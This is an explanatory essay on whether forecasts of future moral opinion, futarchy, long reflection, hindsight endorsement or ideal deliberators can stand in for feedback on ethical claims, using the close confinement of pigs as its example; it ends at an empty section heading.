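# Proxy Feedback Signals for Normative Claims

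## Why do ethical claims lack feedback, and what could stand in for it?

A normative claim is a claim about what is good, right or ought to be done, such as "keeping pigs in close confinement for meat is seriously wrong." People who make factual claims, such as "most sows in this barn have shoulder ulcers," often get a feedback signal, a later observation that shows them how close they were to correct. For example, engineers can learn that a bridge was badly designed when it falls down. People who make normative claims seem to get no such signal, so a society could be badly wrong about pigs for centuries without any visible failure.

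Philosophers, economists and writers on artificial intelligence have proposed several substitutes for feedback. Each relies on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for a target nobody can measure. Here the target is whether the claim about pigs is true, and the proxy might be the opinion people will hold in fifty years or the verdict of citizens who have lived under a ban. How much a proxy can support depends on how well it can do what ordinary feedback does.

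### What ordinary feedback does

Forecasting has the most explicit version of such feedback. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested AI forecasting systems on 287 yes-or-no questions, all dated 1 July 2026. One asked whether the first official estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter would exceed 0.6%, the first estimate for the previous quarter. Every question came with a rule naming the source that would settle it, in this case an Office for National Statistics release on 13 August. That release is the question's resolution, the event or ruling that settles a forecasting question and determines the payments on any bets. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a similar test environment, the resolution criteria specify the exact event, the measurement source and the date, and the instructions warn forecasters that predicting the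 wrong quantity scores zero "however sound the reasoning".

The forecaster gives a probability p, and the outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared gap between them, (p − y)², averaged over all the questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

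The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting their true beliefs. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't control the second term and can bring the first to zero only by reporting p = q. Someone who believes 0.8 expects to score 0.16 by reporting 0.8, but 0.20 by exaggerating to 1.0. Honest reporting gives the best expected score for any outcome y, whether or not y is tied to what is right. If y is the result of an opinion poll, for example, the rule elicits honest beliefs about the poll.

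Wang and colleagues could measure the systems' errors because they knew the outcomes. The best system's squared error was only about 31% lower than that of a constant 0.5 forecast, and on about a quarter of the questions the systems did worse on average than that constant. The researchers also found causes for some of the failures. In some cases the systems relied on unofficial reports instead of newer official statements, and in others they followed a public consensus that turned out to be wrong. The researchers could detect this second kind of error only because the outcome was separate from the consensus.

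Software is similar, since a program either runs correctly or does not. *AI for AI for epistemics*, an essay on building tools for better reasoning, attributes part of the strength of AI coding systems to this access to ground truth. It contrasts code with conceptual clarifications. A reader may find a clarification satisfying even if it clarifies nothing, and there is no obvious test to tell the difference.

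### What arrives in the case of the pigs

There are plenty of observations about confinement. In 2022 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) published a scientific opinion on farmed pigs. EFSA's *Farm to Fork* announcement reports that its experts judged 16 welfare consequences, including restriction of movement, highly relevant for their severity, duration and frequency. *Welfare of pigs on farm* (Spoolder, 2022), a set of slides on the opinion, lists signs that an inspector can look for in sows kept in individual stalls: changes of posture, abnormal ways of lying down, shoulder ulcers and calluses. If a farmer predicts that moving the sows into groups will reduce the ulcers, someone can test the prediction by counting them.

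Nobody can count wrongness the way they can count ulcers. Two people may agree about every ulcer and still disagree about whether the harm to the sows outweighs the benefit of cheaper pork, or whether a pig's suffering puts people under any obligation at all. Getting from the ulcers to "seriously wrong" requires a further premise, such as that it is seriously wrong to cause this much suffering for a benefit of this size, and inspecting the stalls provides no evidence for or against that premise.

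Courts and legislatures issue verdicts that a forecaster could bet on, but these verdicts don't settle ethical questions. On 25 November 2026 the EU's General Court ruled against the European Commission in a case about caged farm animals. According to the Danish outlet Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (2026), the Commission had promised in 2021, after a petition with nearly 1.4 million signatures, to propose a ban on cages by the end of 2023. It never did, and the court held that it owed the petitioners a new timetable. The judges ruled on the Commission's duty to answer a citizens' initiative, which would also apply to an initiative on another subject. The Commission also plans new rules for pigs by July 2027, with pens in place of crates. Those rules, if they come, will settle what the law is but not whether crates are wrong, since legislatures can forbid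 harmless things and permit terrible ones.

In an easier case, someone apologises on a friend's advice and a long quarrel ends. They then have some evidence that the advice was good, because hardly anyone disputes that ending the quarrel was a good result, and they can feel the difference themselves. With the pigs, people dispute what counts as a good enough result and for whom, and the animals that feel the difference cannot give an ethical judgement.

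Feedback can come from checking an argument as well as from observation. An error in a mathematical proof has no physical effect, but another mathematician or a computer can check the proof line by line. Testing ethical judgments for consistency is a weaker check of this kind. If someone condemns keeping a dog in a crate for life but sees no problem with keeping a sow in a stall, a critic can demand a relevant difference between the animals. If there is none, the person has to give up one of the two judgments, though consistency alone does not determine which.

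### Late evidence and missing evidence

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic, gives a reason to think that ethical claims lack feedback in a different way from factual questions that go unanswered for years. He considers several kinds of claim that are hard to check when made, such as long-range forecasts and arguments that an untried technology is safe. Nobody in 2025 could easily grade the predictions in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, but the evidence for such claims is only late, and people can work around the delay. They can grade shorter or older forecasts, or see how similar safety arguments fared where less was at stake. Wang and colleagues used a workaround of this kind when they posed questions at a past date and showed the forecasters only material published before it.

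Carlsmith writes that in ethics "you never get any empirical feedback of this kind". We can observe moral opinion changing and a consensus forming, but that doesn't tell us whether the consensus is right. Suppose that by 2080 nearly everyone condemns the confinement of pigs. People may have understood something true about pigs, or cheap cultured meat may have replaced pig farming, so that condemning confinement requires no sacrifice. A survey could give the same result in both cases. If economists agree on a growth figure, we can check it against the one the statistics office publishes, but there is no published figure against which to check a moral consensus.

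Good ethical reasoning is also hard to recognise. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (Dai, 2024) compares philosophy with drawing hands, which image generators then did badly, producing hands with four or six fingers, or two thumbs. Wei Dai, a self-taught writer on AI and philosophy, expected the problem with hands to be fairly easy to solve in the long run, because anyone can spot a bad hand, hand anatomy is well understood, and developers can always photograph more hands. Philosophy has none of these advantages. In a later comment, from the time of the 2025 models, Dai noted that AI-drawn hands had become much better, which is roughly what one would expect when every viewer can correct the mistakes.

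A reader pointed out to Dai that the comparison leaves open whether people can tell good philosophy from bad, but only slowly and with great effort, or have no clear standard for judging it. Dai gave some credence to both possibilities. The difference matters a lot for designing a substitute for feedback, because a verdict reached after long thought can correct a quick one only if people can tell good philosophy from bad.

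Some philosophers, such as the logician Timothy Williamson, would reject the whole contrast. Williamson holds that philosophy is a science, and that its methods differ from those of other sciences no more than theirs differ from one another. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) argues that, if he is right, AI systems able to do the other sciences should be able to do philosophy too, though its author thinks Dai is more likely to be right. Even on Williamson's view, somebody has to say what would show that the claim about pigs is false. Mathematics, the most obvious model, has proofs that others can check, but an argument about pigs usually rests on a premise that the other side denies.

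### Four substitutes

The proposals for substitute feedback all begin by replacing the ethical claim with a question that will resolve.

One substitute for feedback is a forecast of later or better judgment. The judges may be real people in the future or an ideal deliberator, a hypothetical judge with more information, time, coherence or impartiality than any real one. It may not be possible, though, to describe such a judge without assuming the answer. Another substitute is futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that voters define a measure of welfare and betting markets choose the policies expected to raise it. Other writers ask which views would survive a long reflection, an extended period in which humanity would deliberate about its values before making irreversible choices. A fourth substitute is hindsight endorsement, a person's approval of a conclusion or decision after living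 with its results.

The table restates the pig claim as a question for each proxy. The dates and thresholds are arbitrary, but a question can't be resolved without them. The last column gives the bridge premise, the normative assumption that connects the proxy's measurement to a conclusion about what is right.

| Substitute | A measurable question about the pigs | Bridge premise |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting later judgment | Will at least 70% of adults in a national survey in 2076 call the close confinement of pigs seriously wrong? | People in 2076 are more likely to be right about this than people today. |
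| Futarchy | Will the welfare measure that voters chose stand higher in 2040 if the country bans confinement than if it does not? | The measure gives everything that matters, pigs included, its proper weight, and policy ought to raise it. |
| Long reflection | After a century of organised deliberation, will most participants accept the claim? | A moral view that survives long deliberation is more likely to be right than one that does not. |
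| Hindsight endorsement | Five years after a ban, will most of the people who have lived under it approve of it? | Living with the results of a decision makes people better judges of whether it was right. |

Two of these questions are about whether a ban is a good idea rather than whether confinement is wrong, because futarchy and hindsight endorsement need a policy or decision to evaluate. Someone can think confinement is seriously wrong and still think a ban is unwise, for example because farmers would move the pigs to a country with worse barns.

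Ordinary measurement needs bridge premises too. The first estimate of economic growth, for example, is a proxy made before all the data are in. But statisticians revise it as fuller data arrive and learn how far first estimates tend to miss. Ethics has no revised figure against which to check a bridge premise. A forecaster might predict the 2076 survey and a thousand later ones perfectly without learning anything about whether the people of 2076 are right. The obvious way to defend the premise is to point to past changes of opinion that were improvements, but calling them improvements already relies on moral judgment, so the defense may be circular.

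A separate problem is contamination, in which the proxy, or the party whose claims it grades, changes the judgment being measured. This could not happen with British growth in the second quarter, because the quarter had ended by 1 July and no forecast could alter what factories had already made. The result of an opinion survey in 2076 is much easier to influence. A widely reported forecast that most people will come to condemn pig farming may lead some of them to condemn it sooner. A meat company with a financial stake in the result could pay for fifty years of advertising, and an adviser who earns a bonus when clients later approve of the advice has a reason to sway their opinions. In each case the question still resolves on schedule and the scores are calculated as usual, but the bridge premise is weakened, since it was plausible, if at all, only for judgments that people had reached in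 some better way.

### Evidence of moral truth, or part of it

The most a substitute could show depends on what moral truth is. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or would think. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines it more loosely, requiring only that moral claims purport to report facts and that some are true. The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* uses the stricter sense, which it calls robust.) If realism is correct, confining pigs could be wrong even if every later generation approved of it, and a survey is at most evidence, like a witness's testimony. A response-dependent view holds that moral truth consists in what certain judges would approve under certain conditions. Antti Kauppinen gives the general form in the encyclopedia's *Response-Dependence*: an action has a moral property if and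 only if subject S would have response R to it in circumstances C. On such a view, if S is ordinary adults, R is disapproval, and C is a week spent in the barns followed by a fair hearing of the farmers, then a poll taken under those conditions would measure the wrongness itself.

For the realist, the proxy provides evidence only if people's moral beliefs respond to the moral facts. Gilbert Harman and J. L. Mackie both argued in 1977 that moral facts do not help explain what we observe, including our own moral beliefs. Upbringing and culture would have led us to believe the same things whatever the moral facts were. If so, polling more people, or later people, adds no evidence about those facts. Some realists answer that moral facts do explain events, as when kindness promotes cooperation. Another reply is that anyone who thinks their own view about pigs is justified, and that a justified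 view must be sensitive to the truth, has already granted that moral beliefs can be sensitive to moral facts. A person who dismisses every proxy on Harman's grounds must therefore explain why their own verdict is any more reliable.

The response-dependent view's advantage also depends on how the conditions C are specified. Kauppinen points out that C cannot mean "whatever it takes to get it right", because then the schema would fit any property, even roundness, since a coin is round if and only if perfect detectors of roundness would judge it round. So someone must specify the judges and the conditions in other terms, and a real survey will match that specification only roughly. For example, the people surveyed in 2076 may never have seen a barn.

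In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that moral questions would be easier to check if moral facts were facts about what we would value under idealised conditions. That seems fair, although nobody has ever been in those conditions. Bentham's Bulldog adds that we cannot verify whether moral facts are of this kind. A poll could not settle the question, because even if every respondent thought they were, a realist would reply that all the respondents were mistaken.

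## Can forecasts of future moral opinion serve as feedback?

Researchers have forecast later American moral opinion on dozens of issues and scored the forecasts. Using such a forecast as feedback on an ethical claim takes several more steps.

### From a survey question to an opinion about pigs

An organiser writes a question about the result of a future survey, such as whether at least 70% of adults surveyed in 2076 will call the close confinement of pigs seriously wrong. Forecasters give their probabilities, and when the survey comes out the organiser scores them, for example with the Brier score. To get guidance before then, the organiser also asks about surveys due in two or four years and gives more weight to the 2076 forecasts of people who predict those well. This assumes that people who can predict opinion four years ahead can also predict it fifty years ahead, which nobody will be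 able to check for decades.

The organiser then has to turn the forecast into a probability that confining pigs is seriously wrong. Let p be the forecast probability that people in 2076 will accept this claim, r the probability that it is true if they accept it, and s the probability that it is true if they don't. The probability that the claim is true is then rp + s(1 − p). With r = 0.9 and s = 0.3, raising the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 raises this probability from 0.60 to 0.78. If r and s are equal, the forecast makes no difference. Someone who expects morals to decay might think r is smaller than s, and should then become less confident that confinement is wrong if the forecast rises. The bridge premise is that r is larger than s, and the survey of 2076 provides no evidence about either number.

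The organiser also has to decide whom to survey and how to count people with no opinion. By 2076 most of today's adults will have died, so the respondents will be largely different people, and they won't include the pigs whose confinement is being judged. If 60% of respondents condemn confinement, 20% accept it and 20% have no opinion, the share condemning it rises to 75% when those with no opinion are excluded. A 70% threshold would therefore be met only if they are excluded.

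The wording of a survey question can matter as much. In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) estimated trends on 33 moral questions from repeated surveys in 94 societies. In one group of 50 societies, the odds that a respondent would say abortion can be justified rose by about a third per decade. Another survey programme, in 14 societies, asked whether abortion is wrong when the family has a low income or when the baby is likely to have a defect, and the answers hardly changed. The two programmes covered different countries, so wording may not explain the whole difference. Still, a forecaster who predicted "growing acceptance of abortion" would have done well on the first question and badly on the other two.

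Even a well-written question can give misleading feedback if the survey changes. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) forecast answers to the 2020 wave of the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since the 1970s. The pandemic delayed the survey until 2021 and forced its organisers to replace face-to-face interviews with an online questionnaire. The response rate fell from 60% to 17%. Some of the apparent change in moral opinion since 2018 may therefore reflect only a change in who answered.

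### How predictable moral opinion is

Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson and their colleagues base their forecasts on what they call moral argument theory. According to the theory, arguments about harm, fairness and liberty appeal to nearly everyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity appeal mainly to conservatives. People occasionally change their minds after hearing an argument, so an opinion that is easy to defend on grounds of harm, fairness or liberty should slowly gain supporters among both conservatives and liberals.

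The group's 2019 study compared the theory with 44 years of American polling. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* reports that the study covered 74 issues, and gives examples. Opinion moved quickly towards accepting same-sex marriage, because supporters appeal to fairness and opponents to authority and purity. It moved more slowly on euthanasia and banning pornography, where both sides have powerful arguments.

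To measure argument advantage, the researchers ask people a moral question, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder. Participants tick the arguments on a standard list that support their own answer, and then those they expect the other side to use. For each widely accepted argument, the researchers subtract the share of participants who connect it with "no" from the share who connect it with "yes". The average of these differences is the argument advantage of "yes", which lies between −1 and 1.

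A forecast starts from the latest survey result and adds a steady drift:

future log odds = present log odds + (α + β × argument advantage) × time

The log odds are the logarithm of supporters divided by opponents, and using them keeps predicted support between 0 and 100%. The researchers estimate α and β from past trends on many issues at once. In the fit for their 2022 paper, α was 0.00 and β was 0.24, so practically all the predicted movement came from the argument advantage.

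Later studies found the same pattern. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and opinion trends on 35 moral policies. Strimling and colleagues measured argument advantage for the 33 issues in the global study with 965 people in the United States and Greece, and found that it had a correlation of 0.63 with the worldwide change in opinion. Acceptance of homosexuality had the largest advantage and moved fastest, with its odds nearly doubling every decade. At that rate, acceptance in a country would rise from 30% to about 45% in ten years.

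All of these correlations concern changes that had already happened. In the 2022 paper, Strimling and colleagues first ran backtests, "predicting" the 2018 survey results from earlier data. They then published forecasts for the next survey before its results were out. The table gives the average squared error, in squared percentage points, of their method and two simpler ones.

| Test | Opinions | No change | Past trend continues | Argument advantage |
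|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest from 2010 to 2018 | 63 | 44.9 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Real forecast for 2021 | 60 | 32.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| Real forecast, without 14 opinions tied to political events | 46 | 21.3 | 18.3 | 15.7 |

In the backtest, the method had less than half the error of a no-change forecast. But participants rated the arguments years after 2010. By then, for example, the campaign for same-sex marriage had made the fairness argument familiar. The ratings may therefore reflect the changes they are supposed to predict. The 2025 paper acknowledges that nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages stay the same over time.

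The real forecast avoids this problem, and it did less well. Its error was about 9% lower than a no-change forecast's, but no lower than that of a forecast that continued past trends. It got the direction of change right for 68% of the opinions, compared with 60% for the past-trends forecast and an expected 50% for guessing. Leaving out opinions connected with the protests after the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol improves the results, but the researchers decided to do this after seeing the data. Three years is also a short time to test a theory about slow drift, and the switch to an online survey added noise. The researchers published forecasts for every second year up to 2030, so later surveys can provide a fairer test.

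The proposed mechanism also has some experimental support. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people arguments on nine moral issues. Arguments from harm and fairness were generally more persuasive than arguments from loyalty, authority or purity, especially among liberals.

The method needs no history of polling, so a researcher could apply it to the pigs within weeks. Opponents of confinement would mostly argue from cruelty, a harm argument, and defenders might argue from the farmer's liberty. If cruelty had the larger advantage, the theory would predict growing condemnation. That prediction might be wrong, as the one about immigrants was. Participants connected fairness and the other widely accepted arguments with giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, yet public support for doing so fell. Strimling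 and colleagues suggest that the growing number of migrants raised concerns that no list of moral arguments includes. Concern about the price of meat could similarly affect opinion on confining pigs.

### Forecasters who expect the world to agree with them

Strimling's group used a formula, but most forecasting projects rely on people, who have moral views of their own. In *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017) asked 254 Americans for their views on nine topics, including abortion, same-sex marriage and soft drinks, and for their predictions about how other people's views would change. On every topic, most participants predicted movement towards their own side, from 64% for basketball to 91% for support for Donald Trump. Some of them may have held the view that was in fact gaining ground, so comparing the two sides of an issue is more informative. Among participants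 who wanted easier access to abortion, 91% predicted that support for easier access would grow, compared with 47% of those who wanted access to be harder.

Financial incentives did not remove the bias. In another study, 602 participants estimated how support for Trump among people taking the survey would change over a year, and an accurate estimate could earn them an extra dollar. Trump's supporters and opponents still gave different estimates. Asked directly, supporters expected 57% support a year later and opponents expected 29%, although their estimates of current support were closer, at 49% and 37%. A proper scoring rule wouldn't help here, because it rewards people for reporting what they believe, and these participants were apparently already doing so.

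An organiser can reduce the bias by recruiting forecasters from both camps, since their errors would partly cancel. This is harder for a question about pigs if the people who volunteer to forecast moral opinion mostly share one outlook. Another of the experiments suggests an easier remedy, which is to have forecasters first consider why a sensible person might disagree with them. Rogers and colleagues asked 277 people whether Apple's or Android's phone software would be more popular in five years. Of those who first wrote down why a sensible person might share their own preference, 85% predicted that their favourite would win, compared with 70% of those who wrote about why a sensible person might prefer the other system. The writing task also changed how objective people thought their preference was, and the researchers concluded that people expect more future agreement when they regard a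 view as objective. If the same holds for ethics, people who regard their moral views as facts will tend to be the most biased forecasters of moral opinion.

People may also underestimate how much their own values will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked 2,717 adults to rate the importance of ten basic values, such as security, success and hedonism. Some then rated them as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared, for example, 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' memories of the same decade of life. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered.

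Critics doubted that this comparison showed an error. The psychology writer Christian Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on memories instead of following the same people over time. The study partly addressed this objection for personality by using a separate survey that had tested 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. Their personalities had changed roughly as much as participants in the new study remembered changing, and more than those participants predicted they would change. The study included no such check for values.

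The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a statistical objection, which David Berreby explains. One of the studies asked people whether each of five preferences, such as their favourite food, would be different in ten years. Suppose each has a 60% chance of staying the same. Then "the same" is the best answer to all five questions, even for someone who expects two of the five to change. The objection doesn't explain every result, because in another study people said how much they had changed or would change "as a person", and the gap appeared there too.

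A later dispute concerned life satisfaction. A study that followed American adults over time found that most people were accurate or expected too much change. Quoidbach's team replied in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (2020) that the study had looked at average trends instead of individual differences. Busseri and Harris (2020) answered that the two sides disagreed because one counted the direction of change and the other only its size. If half the population becomes more satisfied and half becomes less satisfied by the same amount, individuals can change a lot while the average stays the same. Opinion surveys record the average, so a forecaster can underestimate how much individuals change and still predict the survey correctly. The illusion is a more serious problem for anyone who asks people to predict their own later conclusions.

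### Language models tuned on nine centuries

A longer backtest would help show whether anyone can predict moral change over fifty years or more, but the General Social Survey only goes back to 1972. For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead collected 38 gigabytes of books, legal documents and other writing from the 13th to the 21st century. They tuned language models on each century's text to stand in for the people of the time, then asked each model 5,104 questions about morals and worldview and summarised its answers as a list of 19 numbers, called its value profile.

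In the PG-Predict task, an AI system receives the preferences of one century after another. After each step, the researchers measure the cosine similarity between the system's value profile and that of each century. Cosine similarity is 1 when two profiles point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For every possible starting century, the researchers find the highest similarity among that century and all later ones, and add it to the score.

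For example, suppose there are three centuries, and a system's profile has a similarity of 1 with the first, 0.5 with the second and 0 with the third. Its closest match is 1 among all three centuries, 0.5 among the last two and 0 in the last alone, so it scores the sum, 1.5. A system with the opposite similarities, 0, 0.5 and 1, matches the third century most closely in every case and scores 3. Systems therefore do best by resembling the latest century.

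The researchers tried a simple method and several extrapolating methods. The simple method trains the system on the preferences of the most recent century it has seen. The extrapolating methods project the pattern of past changes one or two centuries ahead and train on the result. The researchers combined each method with two standard training techniques. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first builds a separate model to score answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips that step. At each century, the system either continued from its previous version or started afresh. The table shows the PG-Predict scores, where higher is better.

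| Method | RLHF, continuing | RLHF, afresh | DPO, continuing | DPO, afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent century | 23.3 | 16.8 | 31.7 | 31.3 |
| One century ahead | 5.1 | 27.2 | 31.3 | 31.0 |
| Two centuries ahead | 18.1 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 29.8 |

The simple method, which makes no predictions, scored highest. Extrapolation improved the scores in some combinations with RLHF but made them slightly worse with DPO. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and found that their models had only a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. Nearly all the text is in English. The models also began as versions of Llama 3, a 2024 model that had already been trained on modern text, so even the "13th-century" model had been exposed to arguments for the abolition of slavery. A cleaner experiment would train a model from scratch on texts written before a certain date and ask it to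 predict the opinions of the following century.

Better data would not change what the PG-Predict score rewards. The score goes up whenever a system's values come closer to those of later centuries. If the 21st century had brought slavery back, a system that predicted this would have scored higher. Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as "strictly value-neutral" because they made no assumptions about the direction of moral progress, and they didn't write a list of good values into the benchmark. But they also call the score a "measure of progress", which it is only if later values are better, and the benchmark cannot test whether they are.

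### From "will be believed" to "is right"

Moral opinion can get worse. A perceptive observer in Berlin in 1928 might have foreseen how respectable it would be to hate Jews by 1938. That forecast would have scored very well, but it would have been no evidence about how Germans ought to treat Jews.

Recent surveys contain less extreme examples. In data collected by Strimling and colleagues, the odds that a respondent would say parents can be justified in beating their children rose by about 15% per decade across 35 societies. The odds of accepting that people may keep money they find rose by about 40% across 16 societies. Some of these trends rest on only two surveys per country, so they may not be real. If they are, someone who takes later opinion as a guide must either conclude that beating children is probably more acceptable than people used to think, or set the trend aside because beating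 children is wrong, in which case they did not need the forecast.

The choice of date can also reverse the answer. According to an article published by the World Economic Forum (2019), moral language about harm became less prominent from 1900 to the 1970s, apart from increases around the world wars, and then rose steeply from about 1980. A forecaster in 1970 who extended the trend would have got the next decades wrong. And if later opinion is better, both the decline and the rise that followed it were improvements. Surveys on pigs in 2076 and 2126 could disagree in the same way, and the organiser has no neutral reason to choose one over the other.

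A defender of forecasts could reply that opinion does not drift at random. If moral argument theory is correct, it moves because some arguments persuade more people than others, which resembles reasoning. But in the group's computer model of this process, nothing depends on which opinion is true. Simulated people meet and sometimes adopt each other's opinions. Conservatives are equally likely to switch in either direction, but liberals are less likely to give up the opinion with the argument advantage than to adopt it. Support among liberals therefore rises, and conservatives follow because they now hear that opinion more often. The opinion wins because its arguments appeal to both groups while the opposing arguments appeal to only one.

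People who believe that only harm and fairness matter in ethics will see this as a society gradually responding to the right reasons, while those who believe that authority and purity matter too will see arguments losing influence because fewer people are willing to listen to them. Both groups can accept every forecast the theory produces and still disagree about which kinds of argument should persuade people, and an opinion survey can't settle that disagreement.

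The people grading a backtest of later moral opinion would themselves hold the opinions whose reliability they want to test. An organiser might take moral disputes from 1800, look up which side later opinion favoured, and check how often that side was right. Later opinion would do very well, since it came to condemn slavery and support votes for women, and the graders share those views. Hedoin notes in *"Demoralization" and Moral Progress* that what some people count as progress others count as regress.

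This kind of grading would make history look like progress even if opinion changed at random. Imagine a value that moves one step up or down at random each decade. After n decades, its average squared distance from where it started is n, so the average squared distance from today's value is 20 for the value of twenty decades ago and 5 for the value of five decades ago. Anyone who takes today's value as correct will see past opinion steadily approaching the truth, and so will someone a century later who takes the different value of their own time as correct. Strimling's forecasts suggest that real opinion has some steady direction, but history would look like progress even without one.

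Publishing a forecast can even give the forecasters control over the result. Suppose experts announce that the 70% threshold for condemning pig confinement will probably be reached. Food companies and politicians adapt, and the chance of reaching it becomes 90%. If the experts instead announce that it probably won't be reached, campaigners lose heart and the chance becomes 10%. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 would then both be accurate, and each would have an expected Brier score of 0.09. The experts would in effect be choosing the moral opinion of 2076, and their choice wouldn't affect their expected score.

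Good news can also make supporters do less. In 2014, Rogers and colleagues worked with a Democratic fundraising organisation that sent emails to about 660,000 addresses. Half the emails reported a poll in which the party's candidate for governor of Florida was ahead, and these brought in 145 donations. The other half reported a poll in which the candidate was behind, and brought in 196. An election a few months away is very different from moral opinion in fifty years, but campaigners against pig confinement might also relax if they heard that future opinion would favour their view. This would matter particularly for moral argument theory. Strimling told Nautilus that for public opinion to move, "you need to deploy effective arguments", and people have to be discussing the question.

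### Changes of opinion that look like learning

Some past changes of moral opinion seem to have been a kind of learning, for reasons that do not depend on approving of the new opinion. Until the 1980s, many surgeons operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they believed that newborns hardly felt pain. Researchers then showed that these operations caused strong stress reactions and that anaesthetics reduced them, and doctors came to regard the old practice as terrible. Doctors already believed that it was wrong to cause a baby needless pain, but they changed a factual belief that researchers could test.

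A forecast of this change in 1975 would have given surgeons a reason to reconsider, provided it was based on what researchers were likely to find. The same could be true of forecasts about pigs. People today have reason to suspect that they are missing something if forecasters expect confinement to be condemned because people will know more about what sows feel, but not if they expect it to be condemned because cultured meat will be cheap.

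This is probably the best case for treating later opinion as evidence, but it covers only part of the dispute. New facts about suffering can change the minds of people who already think that a pig's suffering matters, but they are no argument against someone who denies that it does. Learning can also be hard to recognise while it happens. In the early twentieth century, many educated people in Europe and the United States came to support the compulsory sterilisation of people they considered unfit. They believed that the new science of heredity supported them, so their change of mind must have felt like learning too.

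An organiser can partly account for the difference by asking forecasters why they expect opinion to change, as well as how much. The organiser could also ask about a narrower group, such as people in 2076 who have visited a pig farm and can still buy cheap pork from confined animals. Their opinion would be less likely to reflect ignorance or a change in prices. But the organiser has to decide which experiences and incentives make someone a better judge of how to treat pigs. Each added condition also makes the question less about what the public will think and more about what an ideal deliberator would think.

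## Can the verdict of ideal deliberators be defined without assuming the answer?

A survey in 2076 will include people who have never seen a pig farm, people who own shares in one and people who answer in ten seconds. Ideal deliberators don't have these defects, because we can define them as informed, impartial and patient. In Berlin in 1928, knowing what such deliberators would say about the treatment of Jews would have been a far better moral guide than a correct forecast of opinion in 1938.

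The question about the pigs then becomes whether judges who knew all the relevant facts, had nothing to gain and had all the time they needed would call close confinement seriously wrong. For a moral realist, the bridge premise is that such judges are more likely to be right than ordinary people. On a response-dependent view, their verdict makes the claim true. Either way, the judges can't simply be defined as "always right about ethics", because a forecaster would then have to find out whether confinement is wrong before predicting their verdict.

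### From competent judges to an extrapolated humanity

The political philosopher John Rawls described ideal deliberators in down-to-earth terms in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). His "competent moral judges" need only normal intelligence, an average person's knowledge of the world and the facts of the case. They look for reasons on both sides, reconsider when new evidence appears and try to allow for their own prejudices. They also have a "sympathetic knowledge" of the interests in conflict, from experience or imagination, and consider each interest as carefully as if it were their own.

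Rawls counted only some of the judgments that competent judges make. The case must be real. The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the verdict, must have looked into the facts and heard all sides, and must feel certain. Other competent judges must have decided similar cases in the same way. The judge must also not reach the verdict by consciously applying a moral principle. Rawls wanted principles that would reproduce the judges' verdicts, and a principle gains no support from a verdict that someone reached by applying it. For the same reason, he defined competent judges by traits that help people find things out, not by their moral opinions. He contrasted this approach with ideologies that reserve moral insight for one race or class.

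Roderick Firth set a much higher standard in 1952. On his theory, to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer knows every non-ethical fact, can vividly imagine every experience, has no stake in the case, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth left ethical facts out of the observer's knowledge to avoid a circular definition. Nir Ben-Moshe notes in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that Firth thought any plausible description of such an observer would be "a partial description of God".

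Other philosophers replaced this godlike stranger with an improved version of the person who needs advice. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they were fully and vividly informed and reasoned without error. David Lewis held in 1989 that values are what we would want to want after imagining them as fully as possible. Railton's formula is about what is good for a person, so by itself it gives a farmer's improved self no reason to mention the sows.

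Michael Smith extended the idea to morality in *The Moral Problem* (1994). As he restates it in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), what is desirable is what a person would want if their beliefs contained no ignorance or error and their desires formed a maximally coherent and unified set. This improved self advises the actual person rather than serving as a model to copy. For example, a fully informed farmer has no need to visit a barn, but would want the actual, ignorant farmer to visit one. Smith added that every possible being who met these conditions would have to reach the same basic desires. Agreement among actual people would not be enough, because it could be accidental. If everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, that would not make pleasure objectively good.

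In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole and proposed it as a goal for a very powerful AI system. He called it coherent extrapolated volition, meaning what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The system would act on these wishes only where they agreed.

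### Informed judges who disagree

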